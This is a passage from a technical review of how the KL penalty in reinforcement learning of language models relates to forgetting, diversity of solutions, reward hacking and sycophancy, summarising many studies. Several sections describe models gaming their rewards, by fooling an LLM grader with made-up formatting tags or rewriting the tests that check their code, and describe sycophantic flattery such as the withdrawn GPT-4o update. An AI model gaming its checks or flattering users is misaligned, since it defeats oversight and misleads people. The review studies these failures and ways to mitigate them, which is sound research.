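Later experiments found a looser relationship between forward KL and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variance.

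The table gives their results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each cell shows the KL from the starting model on the training task, followed by the average drop, in percentage points, on other tasks.

| Training method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 1.5; 0.6 | 0.4; 0.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |
| Supervised, on the starting model's own correct answers | 25.0; 3.0 | 3.0; 14.0 | 896.1; 19.5 |
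| Supervised, on a larger model's correct answers | 47.8; 6.2 | 9.2; 11.9 | 846.6; 29.5 |

Reinforcement learning has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every column. Between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL has the larger drop only on IFEval. The same is true for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so in four of the six comparisons between supervised methods, the one with the larger KL has the smaller drop. KL also predicts drops poorly across tasks. Reinforcement learning on Countdown gave this Qwen model a KL of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, while supervised training on MMLU gave it a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points. Some of these mismatches may be noise, since Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples.

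Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) also tested the law, on models that were learning new facts, in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained post-trained models on either KUP, a set of 5,000 invented news-style passages that contradict what the models know, or BioASQ, a set of biomedical documents. For two of the models, they correlated KL on the training documents with the loss of skill in mathematics and in following instructions. All four correlations were positive on KUP (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four were negative on BioASQ (−0.40 to −0.55).

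These negative correlations are weak evidence against the law. Each was calculated from six trained models, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the eight correlations, positive or negative, comes close. Training on BioASQ also caused less forgetting, which left less for KL to predict.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the link between KL and forgetting depends on the training method. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and keep a weighted average of the ones that do well. Under this method, KL rose during training as accuracy on an old task fell. Under GRPO, accuracy on the old task stayed stable over a broad range of KL values.

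The law holds up as a rough ranking of training methods. Fitting a model to outside answers usually moves it further from the base model on the new task, and harms its other abilities more, than training it on its own fresh answers. *GFT* (2026) finds the same ordering in a small Qwen mathematics model. The stronger claim, that KL on the new task determines forgetting, holds in ParityMNIST but fails when language models train on different tasks. For a developer who already uses reinforcement learning, KL measured on the training task is weak evidence of what the model has forgotten, and testing the old abilities directly is much better.

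### Does a stronger anchor reduce forgetting?

Even a perfect correlation between KL and forgetting would not show that raising β helps. Chen and colleagues tested whether it does by running GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0, with the starting instruction-tuned model as the reference. The balance of learning and forgetting was similar at both values, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval.

They credit the use of fresh samples instead. Supervised training on answers that the model regenerated at the start of each epoch caused little or no forgetting, while training on answers sampled once from the starting model caused a lot. A simulation suggests an explanation. It represents the starting policy as two bell curves, one for old abilities and one closer to the new task. Reinforcement learning moves the second curve towards the new task and leaves the first nearly intact, while supervised training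 draws probability away from the first. With only one curve, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised training. It also starts to cause forgetting with two curves when the new task is far from both. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to protect old abilities only if the starting model can already do something close to the new task.

Luo and colleagues chose harder conditions. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. "Learning" is the accuracy on each task just after training on it, averaged over the five tasks, and "final accuracy" is the average accuracy after training on all five.

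| Method | Learning | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a related algorithm | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused a good deal of forgetting here, though less than supervised training did. The KL penalty reduced GRPO's learning by 0.7 points on this model and raised its final accuracy by 3.7 points. Across the three model sizes tested, the penalty always reduced learning but did not consistently improve final accuracy. CPO instead penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It kept KL on the old tasks' prompts much lower than GSPO did, which is desirable under the bound, without storing any old data.

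Adding a KL penalty to supervised training also gives mixed results. Padmanabhan and colleagues used β = 0.1, with the post-trained model as the reference. When they trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on KUP, its mathematics score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty but only to 36.2 with it. The model also learned less with the penalty. Its score on questions about the KUP passages rose from 26.4 to 37.4, compared with 44.6 without the penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty did not preserve instruction following, which fell from 85.3 to 68.1 without it and to 64.9 with it.

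In those experiments, the skills that had improved most in post-training (mathematics, coding and instruction following) also declined most when the models trained on new documents. Across the seven skills tested, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models, and 0.56 for the fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on documents pushes a model back towards its pretrained state. Anchoring to a raw base model would do little to preserve these skills, because the base model is much worse at them.

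Chen and colleagues trace the term "alignment tax", for abilities that decline in post-training, to work from 2022. To counter this decline, OpenAI mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning from human feedback for its InstructGPT models. This is a form of replay, in which part of the training loss comes from old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) develops a version in which the model generates the old examples itself, and one of the losses it tests is forward KL on those examples. It reports that learning a new task need not cause forgetting as long as the loss includes past data, though model capacity and learning rates also matter. Applying the KL anchor to old prompts therefore looks more promising than strengthening it on new ones.

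### Variety among correct answers

A model can also lose alternative solutions while its accuracy holds steady or improves. The exact optimum would keep the base model's relative proportions of equally rewarded answers. In practice, training samples a common solution more often and so reinforces it more often, which makes a small early lead grow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the goal of maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove.

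For pass-or-fail rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that a network that cannot represent the optimum exactly will concentrate on a few correct answers, and on fewer as β falls. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, where the reward term is multiplied by 1/β and so overwhelms the term that preserves variety when β is small.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the effect with ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several solutions, such as colouring the points of a graph. A program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it uses. Diversity is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions,

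1 − Σ q(c)²,

where q(c) is the share of correct answers that use solution c. Two equally common solutions give 0.5, a 90 : 10 split gives 0.18, and a single solution gives 0. Reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 comparisons.

They then varied β from 0.001 to 0.3 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, anchoring it to its own initial version. Averaged over three types of problem, a larger β kept more diversity but lowered the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct. Results varied widely by task. On PantryPlan, a planning task with ingredients, the initial model already had a diversity of 0.91. The model trained at β = 0.3 had a diversity of 0.93 and solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, a set of algebra problems, the model trained at the same β had a diversity of only 0.10 and solved 21%.

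Their alternative to a strong anchor is to store one example of each correct solution the model finds and rehearse them all equally. This solved 82% of the algebra problems, but with a diversity of only 0.04. On PantryPlan it did worse than the anchor on both measures, solving 80% of problems with a diversity of 0.56. An anchor can preserve only the variety that the reference model has, while rehearsal is limited to the solutions found in training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis. It finds that a KL penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy when the base model is reasonably capable, and may hinder learning when the base model is weak.

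The direction of the KL may also matter. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with reverse KL, or with no KL term, became less likely to solve a problem within several attempts and lost earlier abilities. Reverse KL produced a single style of solution, whereas forward KL produced several.

Leading models also commonly give answers with little variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, 128 graph-colouring problems and sampled eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. We can't infer from this how much the anchor matters at that scale, because the comparison did not vary how the model was trained.

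### Forgetting and failing to learn

The low algebra score at β = 0.3 is a failure to learn the new task, which is easy to confuse with forgetting. A model has forgotten an ability if it scores lower than it did before training, and it has failed to learn a new task if it scores lower than it would after the same training with a weaker anchor. Averaging old and new tasks into one capability score hides this difference, which matters because lowering β may help a model learn but will not protect its old abilities.

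The exact solution shows when an anchor is too strong for a task. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). The table gives the resulting success rates for a task the reference model gets right 1% of the time and for one it gets right once in a million attempts.

| Reference model's success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
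|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 22% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 2% | over 99% |

An anchor that hardly affects a familiar task can thus make an unfamiliar one practically unlearnable. These figures apply to a penalty on whole answers and to training that reaches the optimum, but real training may stop well short of it. *PrAg-PO* (2026) ran GRPO on mathematics at β = 0.04, which is a weak anchor by the formula. The penalty delayed training collapse but left accuracy much lower than with the paper's own method, and the paper attributes this to reduced exploration. A model that rarely tries new solutions may not find the correct ones during training, even if the optimal policy would give them almost every time.

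## Reward hacking when the anchor is weak

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It becomes possible when the proxy reward used in training differs from the quality the designers want. With a weak anchor, true quality often improves at first and then declines while the proxy reward keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

### Why quality rises before it falls

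Write U for an answer's proxy reward and V for its true quality. The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(U/β), so weakening the anchor means raising 1/β. Differentiating the average quality with respect to 1/β gives

d E[V] / d(1/β) = Cov(V, U),

where the average and the covariance run over the answers the model gives at that β. Average quality rises as long as the higher-scoring answers among them also tend to be the better ones.

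In the earlier three-answer example, the covariance is positive while the useless answer is still common, because even a crude reward model gives that answer a low score. The covariance turns negative near β = 0.48, once most of the probability is on the other two answers, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order. Below that value, weakening the anchor further lowers quality.

Random error in the reward is not enough to cause the decline. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

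Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(noise) )

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, and quality never falls. A fall requires errors that depend on the quality of the answer, or noise with much more extreme values.

### Measuring the curve

Tracing the whole curve with human raters would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in their place. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL from the supervised fine-tuned starting model, the gain in gold score follows

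best-of-n: d · ( a − b·d )

reinforcement learning: d · ( a − b·log d ).

Here a sets the early gain and b sets how soon over-optimisation cancels it. (The paper's symbols for these are α and β, but its β is not the anchor strength.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

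Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judges quality.

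In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they turned it off for all their other experiments. If the result holds elsewhere, the penalty coefficient β determines where training ends on the curve of gold score against KL, and only a better reward raises that curve.

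The 2022 work found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain in quality cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the KL in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving further cannot raise the ceiling, and it risks over-optimisation. The useful KL grows slowly with data, since doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats.

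Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain rose in line with √(log M), which explained about 95% to 99% of the variance, although log M fitted the smallest proxy about as well. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of using reinforcement learning, which uses more KL for the same gain, so the growth with log M may be a better guide for training than any particular number of nats.

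### How a tiny KL can permit a huge reward

A small KL guarantees a small change in average reward only if extreme rewards are rare enough. When the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, a model within K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, so half a nat allows an increase of at most one standard deviation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no such limit exists for a heavy-tailed reward, one whose probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

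If the reference model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, its average reward is 1.5. A tuned model could differ from it only by giving answers with rewards above some threshold more often.

| Threshold | Reference model's chance of exceeding it | New model's chance | New average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 |
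| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 16.5 | 0.00003 |

The average reward in every row is eleven times the reference model's, yet the KL shrinks towards zero down the table. The KL is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it has grown. From each row to the next, the probability falls a hundredfold while the logarithm grows by about half or less. If true quality is normally distributed, a KL of 0.0024 nats allows its average to change by at most 0.07 standard deviations, so nearly all the extra reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. No β prevents it, because with a heavy-tailed reward the normalising total Z in the exact solution is infinite at every anchor strength, and the objective has no maximum.

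The opposite holds if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided quality has no upper bound. Errors can average zero at every level of quality without being independent of it. For instance, a reward may be exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Strong enough optimisation then selects middling answers with errors that raise their reward.

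Existing reward models do not seem to produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random tokens and on text from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the base model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. They suggest that the over-optimisation Gao and colleagues saw came instead from errors that depend on quality.

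The theorem also shows only that such models exist, and training may never reach them. In the first row of the table, a model would have to sample a one-in-a-billion answer before any update could reinforce it. A bounded reward removes the problem. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that capping a reward can misstate the goal when large values are real, as with a trading agent's profits. The forum version of their work, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, suggests limiting how much more likely any single action can become. If no answer could become more than ten times as likely, the rare answers in the table would add almost nothing to the average.

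### A penalty limits how far the model moves

Pass-or-fail rewards are bounded, but the program that grades the answers can still accept wrong ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what a KL penalty guarantees in that case. Suppose training starts at the reference model, which passes with probability s, and follows the exact gradient. The objective, pass rate minus β · KL, starts at s and never falls. Since the pass rate cannot exceed 1,

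KL ≤ (1 − s)/β.

The probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most √(KL/2). If the reference model passes 60% of the time, β = 10 keeps the KL below 0.04 nats and the change in accepted errors below about 14 percentage points. At β = 0.1 the KL can reach 4 nats, where the bound is greater than 1 and so doesn't limit the change at all.

These bounds limit the size of the change, but not its direction. Two tasks can share the same prompts and grading program even though the correct answers in one are the accepted errors in the other. The rewards and the penalty are then identical, so training produces the same model for both. If training makes accepted errors rarer on the first task, it makes correct answers rarer on the second. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method that relies only on the program's grades and a reference model can guarantee fewer accepted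 errors without losing correct answers.

This rules out a guarantee for every possible task, but success on particular tasks is still possible. If the reference model rarely makes errors that the program accepts, staying close to it keeps them rare. But a strong anchor also preserves these errors when the reference model makes them often, along with other inherited flaws that the reward does not penalise.

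Moya and colleagues also trained small simulated policies without an anchor, varying the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. When the share was 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning, even though the pass rate increased in all three cases. When more of the accepted answers are wrong, more of each update reinforces errors.

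Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, trained to replace digits according to a rule. The grading program checked only the last two of twelve digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy the hint sometimes. After 20 rounds of GRPO at β = 0, the program accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the updates to make the errors they found less likely, 95.2% of test answers were correct. The audits provide information about correctness that no choice of β can.

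### Gradient regularisation compared with KL

Another way to limit hacking is to avoid the regions where the reward is least reliable. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where two similar answers get very different scores. True quality should change more smoothly. Their method maximises

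expected reward − γ · ‖gradient of expected reward‖²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the model's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the reward. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, compute the gradient again on the same answers and use the difference. The method needs no reference model.

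They compared it with a KL anchor and with no penalty on Qwen 2.5 models. For general instructions, a reward model supplied the reward, the anchor was the supervised fine-tuned version, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared the trained model's answers with those in the dataset. The mathematics runs used school-level problems and the instruction-tuned starting model as the anchor. A program checked the answers in some of these runs, and a small language model with access to the correct answer graded them in others. The table gives win rates for instructions and true accuracy for mathematics.

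| Task and model size | No penalty | KL anchor | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, program as grader, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, program as grader, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, model as grader, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
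| Mathematics, model as grader, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

How much the anchor helps depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward. When a program graded the answers, the anchor lowered accuracy by 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters and made almost no difference at 1.5 billion. When a language model graded them, the unanchored 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 1.9%, from 37.5% before training. Ackermann and colleagues saw an unanchored model add needless brackets and made-up formatting tags that fooled the grader.

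Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but the comparison is fairer for instructions than for mathematics. For instructions, Ackermann and colleagues tried several values of β, from 0.03 to 0.15 for the two smaller models. For mathematics they used only 0.05, so a better value might narrow the gap. They did not tune γ there either. Their theory assumes continuous answers, but text is discrete, and they acknowledge that a reward can be both flat and wrong.

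They also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model with the current model every 200 steps or so. If each stage reached its optimum, two stages would multiply the original probabilities by exp(reward/β) twice, which is the same as halving β. In practice, the path that training took also mattered. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model won 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference and a tuned β, and no weaker fixed anchor matched the resets.

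### Adding human demonstrations

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations of good answers to add information to the reward. Its method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the trained model's answers from the demonstrations. The reward is the program's result multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration, so an answer must both pass the check and resemble the demonstrations. The discriminator keeps learning as the trained model changes, which makes a trick easy to detect once it becomes common.

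One study compared VARL with ordinary reinforcement learning anchored to a supervised fine-tuned model at β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In one task, models were rewarded for writing stories that a language model judged better than a human story. A stronger anchor kept the stories closer to human ones in features such as tone and pacing, but limited the gain in win rate. Removing the anchor allowed a larger gain, but the stories moved further from human ones. VARL reached a comparable win rate while staying closer to human stories than any of the anchored models did.

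In the other task, Countdown-Code, the model writes a program to solve an arithmetic puzzle and can rewrite the test that checks the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hacked the test more than 96% of the time at every β, compared with 1% of the time with VARL. VARL also raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

Weak anchors are a simpler explanation for the hacking than the KL penalty's focus on individual tokens, which Damani and colleagues blame. They argue that a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, but the KL for a whole answer is the sum of its token-level terms. One in ten demonstrations already contained the hack. If the reference model also hacks 10% of the time, hacking every time adds a KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01 that lowers the objective by 0.023, while passing the test raises it by 1. The experiment does not show what a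 much stronger anchor would do. In theory, it would at best hold the ratio of hacks to honest solutions at the reference model's level, because both get the same reward from the test.

### Training without an anchor

These results help explain why many recipes with verifiable rewards now set β = 0. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as large models trained without the penalty, and Kimi K2 as one trained with it. When a program checks the answers, there is usually less hacking for an anchor to prevent, but the anchor still slows learning and requires running the reference model on every sampled answer. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty is risky when a reward model or a language model grades the answers, as their 1.9% result illustrates.

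Without an anchor, other parts of training still limit drift. PPO, the algorithm that Gao and colleagues used, discourages large departures from a recent copy of the model. They report that this makes the KL from the starting model grow much more slowly, and that it seems to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not identify. But PPO only slows the drift and doesn't cap the total. Because KL behaves roughly like a squared distance, 1,000 updates of 0.0001 nats each, all in the same direction, can add up to about 100 nats.

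Training on the model's own samples also favours solutions close to the starting model, as the forgetting experiments showed, and developers can stop a run when quality on held-out prompts starts to fall. With pass-or-fail rewards, the updates also shrink as the pass rate approaches 100%. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so if all of them pass, none is reinforced. This happens even when the answers pass by cheating. In the digit task, the updates would have shrunk at a pass rate of 99.4%, when nearly all the answers were wrong.

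## Sycophancy

Raters and users often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward built from their judgements can favour a flattering wrong answer over a correct one. With such a reward, weakening the KL anchor can make a model more sycophantic, but does not always do so.

### How training changes agreement

Shapira and colleagues calculate the change exactly for the optimal policy. Take a prompt in which the user states or implies a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if the answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and write w(y) = exp( r(y)/β ) for the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability before renormalising. The normalising total Z is the average of w over the reference model's answers, so the trained model agrees with probability

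E[A · w] / E[w],

where both averages run over the reference model's answers. Subtracting the reference model's own probability of agreeing, E[A], gives

change in agreement = ( E[A · w] − E[A] · E[w] ) / E[w] = Cov(A, w) / Z.

Agreement rises exactly when the reference model's agreeing answers have a higher average w than its correcting ones. This formula gives the total change from the reference model, whereas the covariance formula for reward hacking gave the slope at one value of β. One can estimate the change before training by sampling answers from the reference model and scoring them.

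Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance splits into simpler parts. If the reference model agrees with probability s, then

change in agreement = s(1 − s) · ( W_agree − W_correct ) / Z,

where W_agree and W_correct are the averages of w over agreeing and correcting answers. Under a strong anchor r/β is small, so w is roughly 1 + r/β and, if we set the average reward to zero, Z is roughly 1. The formula becomes

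change in agreement ≈ s(1 − s) · ( mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting ) / β.

When the gap between the two means is positive, the reward is tilted towards agreement on that prompt.

The factor s(1 − s) explains why a confident reference model changes little. With a gap of 0.2 and β = 1, a model that agrees half the time goes from 50% to 55%, while one that agrees 1% of the time goes only to 1.2%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is practically no amplification when the model is confident in the facts whatever the user believes. That holds only while the anchor is fairly strong. At β = 0.04, the same gap multiplies the odds of agreement by about 150, and the model that started at 1% ends up agreeing 60% of the time.

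### Why the effect can reverse

The effect on agreement can change direction as the anchor weakens. W_agree and W_correct are averages of an exponential, so as β falls they increasingly depend on the few highest-scoring answers in each group. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while most corrections earn 0 and a few earn much more. The table shows the results for a reference model that agrees half the time, with one correction in ten earning 3.

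| Anchor strength | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|
| Reference model (β very large) | 50% |
| β = 2 | 55% |
| β = 1 | 48% |
| β = 0.5 | 15% |
| β = 0.25 | under 1% |

The average correction earns only 0.3, so under a strong anchor the model moves towards agreement. As the anchor weakens, the model shifts towards the excellent corrections. If we swap the two groups, so that a few agreeing answers earn 3, agreement first falls to 45% and then climbs to 85% at β = 0.5. In that case, a developer who tested only strong anchors would see sycophancy falling and might weaken the anchor, which would increase sycophancy.

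### How often rewards favour agreement

The reward model's tilt toward agreement comes from the comparisons used to train it. Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create this tilt. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer equals the average log-odds, across these pairs, that raters prefer the agreeing answer.

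This average and a simple majority can favour different answers. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in 57% of pairs, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, at −0.08, so the reward favours correction. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the reward tilts more towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception.

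To measure the tilt, they took factual questions from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, using a system prompt that told the model which kind to write. They scored the answers with three public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

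The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on about 30 to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Some of the higher reward may reflect style, because the instruction to support the user could also make answers warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. The formula also requires averages over the reference model's own answers, but the balanced sample differs from what that model would say unprompted.

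They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour by applying best-of-n selection to a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction of change, but they varied n and did not train models at different values of β.

Further training by reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. Most of the prompts are tilted towards correction, but a large rise in sycophancy on a minority of prompts can outweigh small falls on the rest. Because the comparison includes only one further-trained version, it cannot show how the rise depends on the strength of the anchor.

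### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and started a full rollback the next day.

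The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The covariance formula shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the total reward is the primary reward plus k times the user ratings. If the primary reward favours correction by 0.3 and the ratings favour agreement by 0.5, the total favours correction by 0.3 − 0.5k, so it favours agreement once k exceeds 0.6. Under a strong anchor, increasing β makes the resulting shift smaller but does not reverse it. OpenAI published no anchor strength or KL for the update, so we can't tell whether a stronger anchor would have kept the shift small enough to be harmless.

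Offline tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. User approval was a poor check because the new reward was also based on user approval.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement. They require the trained model to agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, and among all policies that satisfy this they choose the one closest in KL to the ordinary optimum. The result is the optimum for a reward with a penalty λ subtracted from every agreeing answer, where

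λ = β · log( W_agree / W_correct ),

or zero if that is negative. Subtracting λ divides w for each agreeing answer by W_agree/W_correct. The two group averages become equal, and the change in agreement becomes zero.

The penalty therefore reduces the model's sycophancy to the reference model's level, but no lower. If the reference model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, so does the corrected model. Training can still improve the answers within each group and shift probability among the corrections. In the earlier three-answer example at β = 0.5, the penalty lowers the probability of the flattering answer from 0.45 to 0.20 and raises that of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.65.

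A larger penalty can reduce sycophancy below the reference level, but it is no longer the smallest correction and moves the model further from the optimum for the original reward.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single λ that keeps average agreement at the reference level. Both versions need a detector for agreement and a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. If the penalty also applied to prompts with true beliefs, it would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Agreement can be hard to detect because stances are often implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

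They did not test the penalty themselves, but there was an earlier test of a similar one. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward, chosen so that the penalty varied 0.75 times as much between answers as the reward did.

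The test used 300 poems. The language model OpenChat-3.5 gave feedback on each poem three times: with no hint of the user's opinion, after the user said they really liked the poem, and after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. Sycophancy was measured as how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem than when they disliked it. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers by the ordinary reward increased this difference, while selecting by the penalised reward reduced it.

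The penalty thus reduced sycophancy below the unmodified model's level, which the minimal correction, by design, does not do. Papadatos and Freedman changed only how answers were selected, so it remains unclear whether the probe would still work under reinforcement learning, where the model could learn to flatter in ways the probe does not detect. They also left measuring any harm to other qualities for future work.

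### How sycophantic base models are

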